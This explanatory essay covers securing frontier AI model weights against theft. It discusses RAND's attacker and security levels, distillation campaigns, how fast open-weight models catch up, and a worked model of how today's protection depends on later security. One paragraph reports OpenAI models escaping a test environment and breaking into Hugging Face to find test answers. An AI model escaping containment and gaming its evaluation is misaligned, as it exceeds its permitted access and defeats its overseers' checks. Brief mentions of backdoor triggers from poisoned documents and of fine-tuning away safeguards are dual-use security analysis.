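# Protecting AI model weights from theft: how the value of security today depends on security later

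## What are model weights, and what does it take to protect them?

Model weights are the learned numbers inside a trained AI system. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions, with the weights as multipliers. The result is a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. At the start of training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training then feeds the model enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts each weight in whichever direction makes the predictions slightly better. The weights contain everything that the training produced, though nobody can tell what the model is able to do just by reading them.

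A model's weights are stored on disk as a very large file. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, put the size for leading models at terabytes and expected it to grow. The developers of the most capable models mostly keep this file on servers they control. Customers send questions over the internet and receive answers without getting access to the file. Other developers publish the file for anyone to download, and their models are called open-weight models. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights to computers outside the developer's control.

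### Why a copy is enough

Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and these leave out much of the cost of staff and infrastructure. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), or about 750 words of text. For the price of GPT-4's training run, someone who already had the weights could therefore have generated more than 15 trillion tokens. The prices are from 2024, but the gap is so large that changes in the exact figures would make little difference.

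Besides the weights, a thief needs chips to run the model, some engineering skill, and the architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thought an attacker might work out the architecture from the structure of the weight file.

A thief who has the weights can use the model without the developer's permission and get around its safeguards. Some of these safeguards are outside the model. The developer watches for dangerous requests and closes the accounts of people who make them, but it cannot watch a copy on someone else's machines. Other safeguards are in the weights, because developers train their models to refuse certain requests. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a thief can remove these by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples. Justin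 Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, made the same point about published weights to CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, saying that once people can download a model, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

That claim is slightly too strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes one more robust measure, which is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. For most trained-in refusals, however, the evidence supports Nevo and Cappos.

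The developer also cannot undo the theft. A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but stolen weights keep working. Bengio and colleagues discuss this problem for models whose developers published the weights deliberately. Hosting sites can take the file down, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can still run it and pass it on. A spy agency with a private copy is even harder to stop, because there is no hosting site that could remove it. If the developer later fixes a flaw in the model, the fix does not reach the stolen copy. The thief can also take its time searching the copy for weaknesses that the developer's other models may share.

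### Two other ways to take what a model can do

People often use "stealing a model" to mean something other than copying its weights, such as stealing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the term "algorithmic insights" broadly, to include new model designs, ways of cleaning data, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. Such methods are very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

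A thief who steals weights gets one finished model that is ready to use. Stealing a training method instead leaves the thief to supply the chips, data and engineers needed to build a model, but the method can be used on every model built afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which improves a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before it was published would have gained an advantage that carried over from each generation of models to the next.

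Secret methods are also much harder to guard than weights, because someone may be able to give away a valuable idea in a brief remark. A terabyte file of weights has to travel over a cable or leave on a disk, and a good security team can watch for that. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

Distillation means training a model on another model's answers. The imitator sends a great many questions through the ordinary customer interface and trains on the replies, without taking the original file. This produces a new set of weights that behaves somewhat like the original, and the imitator has to pay for the training. RAND counted distillation among the attacks in its study, whose scope included "mimicry" of weights as well as theft. However, the defences against the two have little in common. Securing the file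 doesn't stop a customer from collecting answers to train on. To counter that, RAND's list has measures such as a cap on the number of queries from one account.

Even if a developer's weights were perfectly secure, a departing employee could still reveal its methods, and someone could copy some of its model's abilities through the customer interface.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

How hard is it to keep the file safe? That depends on who wants it. For the 2024 study, RAND's team interviewed some thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that could bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

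- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- unauthorised physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

The length of the list matters because strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. Flawless software does not help if an engineer takes a bribe. Nevo gives the example of a chief executive with 50 employees, each of whom is 98% certain not to steal the weights. Most people could not honestly trust 50 colleagues that much. But if all 50 can read the file and their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%.

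RAND then sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, based on what they can bring to a single operation. Each capacity has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5.

| Attacker capacity | People and time | Budget | Typical cases | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
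| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading state-level attackers |
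| OC5 | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to stop most such operations |

The operational capacity (OC) categories classify operations rather than the organisations that run them. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year and reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so the protection a developer needs depends partly on how badly a government wants its model. Employees fall under OC3 despite having little money because they start with access that an outsider would have to gain.

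RAND deliberately uses weaker wording towards the bottom of the last column. Even SL4 is meant to stop only "most" standard operations, and a state can try again. Suppose, for illustration, that an SL4 system defeats 95% of OC4 operations. Ten independent attempts would still have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND also listed the measures it considered a rough minimum for each level. SL1 is ordinary office security. At SL2, the weights are kept on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, defenders assume that the attacker may already be inside, so staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. SL3 also has two independent layers of defence. SL4 has four layers, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. SL5 has eight layers. Except when the model is serving users, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. In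 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that getting there would probably require help from national security agencies.

The top of the scale is the least certain. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and quibbled over the details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also could not agree on whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Nevo thinks the historical evidence rules out the idea that standard industry practice is enough against states. He finds those who consider defense hopeless closer to the truth but still wrong, since states have failed to get some secrets they wanted. A company that follows RAND's SL4 list to the letter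 has therefore taken the measures that a panel of experts could more or less agree on, but it can't know that they would stop a foreign intelligence service.

Even so, researchers and journalists still commonly use the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their levels for algorithmic secrets on it, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for facilities that would meet SL5. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* called the standards "widely accepted".

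### The public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two earlier leaks come close. In 2023 somebody put Meta's Llama model online, and in 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. Meta gave Llama to more or less anyone who asked and planned to publish it anyway. Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak on an overenthusiastic employee of a customer. Nobody had to defeat serious security in either case, so the leaks are little evidence of how hard it would be to steal a closely guarded model.

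A serious breach and a warning about Chinese hackers made the news in 2026, but neither was a confirmed theft of weights. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the models were looking for the answers to the test, and the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. After the Financial Times report in December, the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) covered the fear that Chinese hackers could steal the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, but offered no evidence that they had.

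A theft of model weights can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such attackers often go undetected for a long time, even when they work on a huge scale. In the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, attackers whom investigators tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in a software update that 18,000 organisations downloaded. According to Nevo, they had about 14 months of undetected access.

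The lack of known thefts is therefore stronger evidence about some attackers than others. Criminals and amateurs tend to sell, publish or boast about what they steal, so a theft by one of them would probably have come out by now. An intelligence service would have every reason to use its copy quietly, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had succeeded. For the attackers in the bottom two rows of the table, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that thefts have not happened.

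Suppose a developer protects one model's weights from even the best hackers in the world. Within months, the developer will probably have trained a stronger model, and its weights are a new file to protect. They are also a more tempting target, and the same attackers have had longer to prepare. Depending on what the attackers wanted the first model for, stealing the second may fully make up for having missed it. If they may steal the next model anyway, it is unclear what protecting this one achieves.

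## What does a thief gain from stolen weights, and for how long?

In the 2024 interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo said that how long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what the thief wants it for. Developers replace their best models within months. He thought this was relevant if the worry is which countries will have the most capable AI, though a theft might still give a country years of advantage. His own main worry was that someone would use a model "to do something terrible", and a stolen copy can still be used for that after the developer has a better model.

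Thieves might also want to sell the model or use it for their own AI research. These gains fade at very different speeds.

### Money and rivalry between states

Money is probably the weakest motive. A thief who sold access to the model would be competing with the victim, which has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the victim could also respond by releasing a better model. Selling openly would also expose the thief. A developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious new competitor's model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a private copy, but Banerjee doubts that private sales would earn much either, since buyers can download models that are only a few months behind.

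The price of a given level of AI performance also falls quickly. Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* show that performance like GPT-4's cost about $20 per million tokens in 2023 and about $0.40 in 2026, a halving roughly every six months. A thief relying on one stolen model for income would have to earn it quickly.

A state has more to gain. Theft can wipe out the victim's lead, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the possible loss at "potentially years" of technological advantage. Some people also value the lead because it leaves room for caution. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. On that view, theft takes away time that the victim could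 have spent on safety. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be and found nobody with a clear answer.

It is less clear how much China wants the best American model. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese developers have mostly competed for wide use, with cheap models that are good enough for many tasks (Lohn 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). China blocks American AI services, and its leaders worry that a foreign model could carry its designers' views or a hidden trigger. But Lohn thinks the motive for theft is growing, because the leading models now give a real advantage in hacking. Their developers also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which are worth stealing too.

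### How quickly open-weight models catch up

A thief's advantage over everyone else ends when an equally good model is free to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long that takes. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a common index to when an open-weight model that matched it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out on November 4, 2026, and matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

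Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects several of its own in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions.

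| Measurement | What it compares | How far open models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores on a general index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Scores on a different general index | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
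| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks should count for somewhat more, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. If open models do worse on those, the usual figure of three or four months is probably too low, though no figure in the table exceeds ten months.

That is hard to reconcile with "years of advantage", at least for models already on the market. Even a country with no AI industry can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so stealing the best released American model would move such a country forward by roughly three to ten months. To gain years, a thief would need to steal a model much further ahead of those it can download, steal one that nobody outside the developer has seen, or have a use for the model whose benefits compound.

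Stealing a model before its release gives the thief a longer lead. Raschka notes that developers may reach a given score in private well before the public sees it. A thief who took Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day would have had 64 days before an open-weight model matched it on Raschka's index, or about five months if the theft had happened three months before release.

The lead may also grow. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind, as the United States makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the US and its allies stop the evasion of chip controls and the copying of American models' answers. Anthropic sells closed models and would profit from such measures. If it is right,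 the measures would make weight theft more tempting, because stolen weights would give a rival a year or two of progress instead of a few months, and the rival would have fewer other ways to catch up.

### Distillation as another route

One of those other ways is distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes their methods. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of the exchanges, targeting coding and tool use. DeepSeek had Claude judge answers in order to train its own model on the judgements. Middlemen supplied the accounts, and one ran more than 20,000 at a time, mixing the copying with unrelated requests to hide it. When Anthropic closed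 accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts on Gemini.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much the copying helped, and Just Security concedes that the benefit is difficult to measure. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argued instead that the model was too good for distillation to explain more than a small part of its strength. The February disclosures are good evidence that the copying happened on a huge scale, but they don't show how much it helped. American developers have since tightened their defences,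 so a widening gap would suggest that distillation had mattered. But the chip rules got stricter at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell the two effects apart.

Rivals have less need to steal weights for any capability they can copy by distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another. Guarding the weights does not prevent this. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation also saves the copier's own chips, because the victim's servers generate the training data. Once one Chinese company has absorbed the gains, others can distil from its model in turn.

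But distillation works only on a model that answers outsiders' questions. Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief something he could not get by downloading an open model or querying a released one through fake accounts. Lohn's example is Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, which was not available to outsiders in April 2026. If China wanted to know what it could do, he said, "they have to steal it". The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise treats internal models as the more serious target.

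### Misuse and AI research

The terrible uses Nevo describes are the main reason to think that a stolen model can stay dangerous after it falls behind the frontier. A thief can strip out the safeguards and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that push developers towards safe behaviour. How long the danger lasts then depends on the defenders.

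In hacking, defenders can be slow even when they have the better model. AI can find a flaw and write the patch, but Lohn says the hard part is installing it on the machines that need it. Operators can't easily restart some systems, and patches occasionally crash computers. Attackers can also study the patch to find the flaw. Epoch tested this in October 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

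Epoch's test also shows a weakness in Nevo's answer. GLM 5.3 is free to download, so nobody needs to steal a model to attack Firefox this way. A dangerous capability can stay dangerous for years, but stealing the weights stops making a difference once an open-weight model can do the same thing. For hacking, Epoch estimates that open-weight models catch up six or seven months after closed models. They could take longer, or never catch up, on dangerous skills that their developers deliberately leave out of training.

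A few months can still be enough, because a thief needs to carry out an attack only once and nobody can undo its effects by publishing a better model. Nevo was most concerned about biology, where he thought large-scale harm most plausible and where defenders have no equivalent of a quick software update. @IT reports the counterargument that the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon are far higher than those to attacking software. If so, a stolen model would remove only some of the obstacles to making a weapon. That lowers the chance of a catastrophe, but not to zero, and the harm could be enormous.

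AI research is different because the thief can keep the gains after the model is obsolete. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times faster. A lagging laboratory that stole it and used it for three months would do work that would have taken 15 months at its old pace, putting it a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. By then the developer might have a better model, but the laboratory would still have its new methods and any models it had trained with them. It might also use the stolen model to help steal the developer's next one.

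The example favors the thief by assuming that all of the research speeds up, including experiments that need scarce chips, and the figure of five is hypothetical. Weights alone also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. But Banerjee points out that if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could ask the model about the company's secret methods.

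The value of a stolen model could depend heavily on when it is stolen. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on SL5 security, expects a "snowball point" when AI does much of the critical research itself and progress accelerates very quickly (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She argues that a developer must therefore guard against sabotage even if China has caught up, because losing weeks or months at that point might mean losing for good. By the same reasoning, a rival that stole the right model at that point would not need the model to stay ahead of the competition for long.

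### Adaptation time and computing power

A thief can't do any of this on the day of the theft, because it takes time to put stolen weights or methods to effective use. This delay is called adaptation time. Engineers have to get the model running on their own chips and connect it to the tools it needs. A cautious government would also want to search it for traps, which is hard. Lohn mentions research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model.

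The time a thief spends adapting a stolen model shortens the period in which it gives them an advantage. If an open-weight equivalent is four months away and the thief needs two months to adapt the model, half of that period is over before they can use it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that while security is weak, competitors can always catch up by stealing weights, provided they are skilled enough to use and improve the model. Thieves with strong AI companies at home best meet this condition, and they also have the smallest gap to close.

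*DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* predicts that China will probably steal key American models, including some that can fully replace human experts. Countries would then differ mainly in how much computing power they have, how long they take to adapt the models, and how well they use them. The post ranks computing power first, partly because the stolen AI could help speed up its own adaptation.

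Running even a single model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's file is about 1.56 terabytes, and the set-up that Mozilla lists for serving it to users has at least 64 specialised AI chips. Many people who can legally download the model therefore can't run it. A government can, but its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. If both countries ran the same model on all of their chips, the United States would have about five times as many copies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects Chinese-made chips to remain expensive and behind the best through 2027 and 2028. China has access to somewhat more computing capacity than its official share, since its companies also smuggle chips and rent them abroad.

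The need for chips limits some thieves much more than others. Serving millions of customers or strengthening a whole economy takes an enormous number of chips. AI research requires running many copies of the model, and still more chips for experiments. A group that wants a handful of working cyberattacks may need only one rack of machines.

### Ord's argument about running costs

Ord (2025) suggests in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the need for computing power could make weights much less worth stealing. Developers used to improve their models mainly by spending more on training. From late 2024 they also got better results by letting a model reason for longer each time someone used it. A thief gets the benefits of longer training free with the weights, but has to pay for longer reasoning on every question.

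In Toby Ord's example, the computing used for training stays flat at about GPT-4's level while the computing used to run the model grows 100-fold. The stolen file then saves the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. That cost has been falling about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve. If it started at the $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4, it would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two.

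Higher running costs, however, would reduce what a thief gains. If each answer took 100 times as much computing, the same money would buy 1% as many answers. Ord also cites an estimate by Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. A 100-fold increase in the computing each copy needs would cut that to tens of thousands.

Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in the computing used to run a model improves its performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training (10^0.7 ≈ 5). The 100-fold increase in his example is therefore worth about 25 times as much training, but the thief gets almost none of that improvement with the file.

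The first assumption has not held up well, because the amount of computation used in training seems to have grown. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its estimates for two models from 2025 are higher, at about three times as much for GPT-5 and about 24 times as much for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch labels these two estimates speculative, and its May 2026 data include none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

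The amount of training is also a poor guide to what weights are worth. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about a quarter as much computing to train as GPT-4. Yet it scores 148 on Epoch's index, against 126 for the original GPT-4. Some of the difference comes from longer reasoning when the model is used, as Ord would expect. But better data and training methods also improve the weights themselves, and a thief gets that benefit without having to discover them. The newest weights may therefore still be expensive to replace, even though Ord is right that recreating an *old* model becomes cheap.

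His claim about use holds up better. Developers now sell the same model at several levels of effort, and which model ranks first can depend on the highest level. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking only at its maximum setting and tied with its rivals one setting lower. A thief with few chips would have trouble matching that top performance across many tasks. But OpenAI's own graphs showed its new GPT-6.2 models reaching most scores at a much lower price than Anthropic's. If part of that saving comes from how OpenAI trained the models, anyone who stole them would benefit from it too.

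Ord describes an exception to his argument. A developer can instead use the extra computing during training, by letting a model think at length, keeping the best results, and training the next model to produce them directly. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, its program for playing the board game Go. The program used its network to search through thousands of possible continuations, trained the network to predict the moves that the search favoured, and repeated the process. The results of the long thinking end up in the weights, so a thief would get them without doing the extra computing. Ord expects developers to use computing in both ways, so his argument will apply only to some improvements.

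It also applies mainly to thieves who want to use the model on a large scale, which is how Ord frames the comparison. He observes that users can spend 1,000 times the usual computing on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest. An intelligence agency looking for a few serious software flaws could do that. High running costs would hardly deter the agency, but they would be an obstacle to a country trying to match the American AI industry with a stolen model. That country would also have to steal again within months, when the next model came out.

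## Why does the value of protecting weights today depend on security tomorrow?

Stopping a theft delays the thief only until they get an equally good model some other way, such as by training one, downloading one, or stealing the developer's next model. The chance of stealing the next model depends on security that the developer may not have built yet. Any estimate of the value of protecting today's weights therefore includes a guess about later security, even if it is unstated.

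A little notation makes the guess visible. Let *a* be 1 if the developer keeps today's model safe and 0 if a thief gets it, and let *b* be 1 or 0 in the same way for later models. W(a, b) is how well things turn out, on any scale where more is better, such as months of lead over a rival. Protecting today's model is then worth

W(1, b) − W(0, b).

Only *a* changes between the two terms, but both contain *b*, so doing the subtraction requires first choosing a value for *b*.

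Setting b = 1 gives a permanent-security counterfactual. It compares a world in which every model stays safe with one in which the thief gets today's model and nothing afterwards. A default-security counterfactual instead lets *b* follow the path that people expect if nobody makes a further effort. Since nobody knows that path for certain, *b* turns into a probability. Write V₁ for the worth of today's protection when later models are safe, V₀ for its worth when the thief gets the next one anyway, and q for the chance of that next theft. The expected worth is

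(1 − q) × V₁ + q × V₀.

If V₁ and V₀ were equal, q would not affect the result and the choice of counterfactual would not matter. When they differ greatly, an estimate that assumes b = 1 can be badly wrong even if everything else in it is right.

Both ways of thinking appear in writing about AI security. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety practices, measures their security plans against "perfect security", a standard of permanent security. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* treats the theft of GPT-4's weights as unimportant compared with the theft of far stronger future models.

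### A worked example

In a scenario that a commenter sketched in an online forum debate about model theft, a leading company or country has a model that can automate about 90% of AI research tasks. The leader also has enough computing power to train a significantly better model in four months. With that model's help, it can train a third by month 8, and this one is basically superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything.

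A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power, so each of the two steps takes it 20 months, five times as long as the leader. If the rival steals nothing, it first needs 18 months to match the leader's current model. The commenter was unsure about these figures and gave 80% ranges of two to eight months for each of the leader's steps and 12 to 24 months for the rival to match the current model.

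The commenter considered only the theft of today's model. The two rows below in which the rival steals the next model are new calculations that extend the scenario. They assume that the rival steals that model as soon as it exists, in month 4, and that the leader keeps the final model safe.

| Today's model | Next model | How the rival gets there | Rival finishes in month | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
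| Safe | Safe | 18 + 20 + 20 | 58 | 50 months |
| Stolen | Safe | 20 + 20 | 40 | 32 months |
| Safe | Stolen in month 4 | 4 + 20 | 24 | 16 months |
| Stolen | Stolen in month 4 | 4 + 20 | 24 | 16 months |

The last two rows are the same because the rival can start from only one model, and it will pick the best it has. A rival that stole today's model in month 0 has spent four months building on it by the time the next model appears. At its own pace, it is a fifth of the way to matching that next model. If it can steal the next model, it drops its own unfinished version and builds on the newly stolen one, as it would have if the first theft had failed.

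The value of protecting today's model can be measured by how long it delays the rival's finish. If later models are safe, the rival finishes in month 58 instead of month 40, a delay of 18 months. If the rival steals the next model, it finishes in month 24 either way, so protecting today's model adds no delay. If the probability of that theft is q, the expected delay is 18(1 − q) months, which is 9 months if q is 50%, 3.6 months if it is 80%, and less than one month if it is 95%. Someone who assumed permanent security and used 18 months when the true risk was 80% would overestimate the value fivefold.

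The zero doesn't depend on the commenter's particular numbers. Suppose the leader takes g months for each generation and the rival, with less computing power, takes k times as long. Starting from today's model, the rival needs two generations and finishes in month 2kg. If it instead steals the next model as soon as that model exists, in month g, it needs only one more generation and finishes in month g + kg. The second date is earlier whenever k is greater than 1, which means that for any rival slower than the leader, promptly stealing the next model makes the earlier theft irrelevant to the finishing date.

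The 18-month figure is much less certain. It is the time the rival needs to match today's model unaided, so anything that shortens it makes protection less valuable. The commenter's range of 12 to 24 months gives a value of 2.4 to 4.8 months when q is 80%. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, predicts that if AI develops quickly, other Western and perhaps Chinese groups will very likely be able to build their own human-level general AI less than a year after the first group does. With a catch-up time of under 12 months, the default value in the example falls below 2.4 months.

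The example also assumes that the rival catches up without stealing any algorithmic secrets, which is optimistic if it can steal a guarded file of several terabytes. RAND warns that the theft or leak of such secrets could save adversaries years of progress. If leaked methods halved the 18 months, protecting today's weights would be worth 9 months with permanent security and 1.8 months with an 80% risk of the next theft. The leaked methods would probably also speed up the rival's later generations, which take up most of its 58 months.

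The commenter based their conclusion on a more cautious calculation. A leader that is afraid of losing will plan for the fastest rival it can reasonably imagine, which in this scenario finishes about five months after stealing today's model. Without the theft, the leader could count on at least 12 more months, so it would have 17 months for safety work and negotiation instead of 5. But again, protection adds those 12 months only if the rival can't steal the next model, and a leader that plans for the worst should plan for that theft too.

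### Where the 34 months come from

The widest gap in the table is the 34 months between month 58, if everything is safe, and month 24, if the rival has stolen both models. Because this gap reflects the theft of both models, it doesn't show that protecting today's weights alone would save the leader 34 months.

Protecting today's model is worth 18 months if later models are safe and nothing if the next one is stolen, so no value of *b* gives 34. That figure comes from changing *a* and *b* together and crediting the whole difference to *a*. When q is 80%, it is more than nine times the actual value of protecting today's model.

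How the 34 months divide depends on which protection is counted first. If the rival would otherwise steal both models, protecting only today's model adds nothing, and then protecting the next one adds all 34 months. In the other order, protecting the next model adds 16 months and protecting today's adds the remaining 18. The Shapley value, a standard way to split a joint gain in game theory, averages each protection's contribution over all possible orders. It gives 9 months to today's protection and 25 to the next model's.

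That may be a fair way to assign credit afterwards, but a developer deciding whether to protect today's model needs to know what its decision will change. If it expects to lose the next model with 80% probability whatever it does now, the answer is 3.6 months, not 9 or 34.

The 34-month figure is right only for deciding on a security project that protects both today's model and the next one. If a new data centre would keep both safe, and the rival would certainly steal both without it, then building it gains the leader 34 months. The figure doesn't apply to a measure that protects today's file and has to be redone when the next model arrives.

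### How the two protections reinforce each other

The difference between V₁ and V₀ measures how much the two protections depend on each other. Statisticians call a quantity like this an interaction:

W(1,1) − W(0,1) − W(1,0) + W(0,0) = 58 − 40 − 24 + 24 = 18.

The interaction here is positive, which means that each protection is worth more when the other is in place. Protecting today's model is worth 0 months if the next model is not safe and 18 months if it is. Protecting the next model is worth 16 months if today's model is not safe and 34 months if it is. If the interaction were zero, the value of each protection would not depend on the other, and the developer could consider them separately. If it were negative, the protections would partly replace each other, so a developer that had one would need the other less.

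Protecting today's model does not delay the rival's finishing date if the rival steals the next one. Protecting the next model, however, delays that date by 16 months even if the rival has already stolen today's, so a developer that has lost one model still has strong reason to protect its successor.

By the same numbers, a rival that already has today's model would finish 16 months sooner by stealing the next one. A rival that failed the first time would finish 34 months sooner, so it has more than twice as much to gain from the second attempt. The formula 18(1 − q) treats q as the same in both cases, but this may not hold. A rival that failed might try harder, and a successful theft might prompt the victim to tighten its security. Banerjee raises the possibility that a thief gets only "one chance" because of this tightening, although he would not be surprised if thieves got many.

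Developers seldom get to choose between perfect protection and none, so it helps to write the example in terms of probabilities. Let p be the chance that today's model stays safe and r the chance that the next one does, which is 1 − q. If the two are independent, the rival's expected finishing month is

24 + 16r + 18pr.

Suppose that p and r are both 20%. Raising p to 30% delays the rival by 0.36 months, or about 11 days. Raising r to 30% delays it by 1.96 months, more than five times as long. Ten percentage points would add more delay on today's model than on the next one only if r exceeded p by at least 89 points, meaning that the next model was almost certainly safe and today's almost certainly lost.

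Developers may still have reason to put some effort into protecting the current model, since ten points of safety may cost far more for one model than for the other, and only the current model's weights can be stolen today. But to justify that spending by the lead it preserves, a developer has to argue either that the protection is cheap or that later security will be good.

### If the next theft comes late

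The example so far assumes that the rival steals the next model on the day the leader finishes it. Real thefts take time to organise, and a developer might protect the file for a while before losing it. The table below varies only the date of the second theft.

| Rival steals the next model in month | Rival finishes if today's model was safe | Rival finishes if it had stolen today's model | Worth of protecting today's model |
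|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 months |
| 12 | 32 | 32 | 0 months |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 months |
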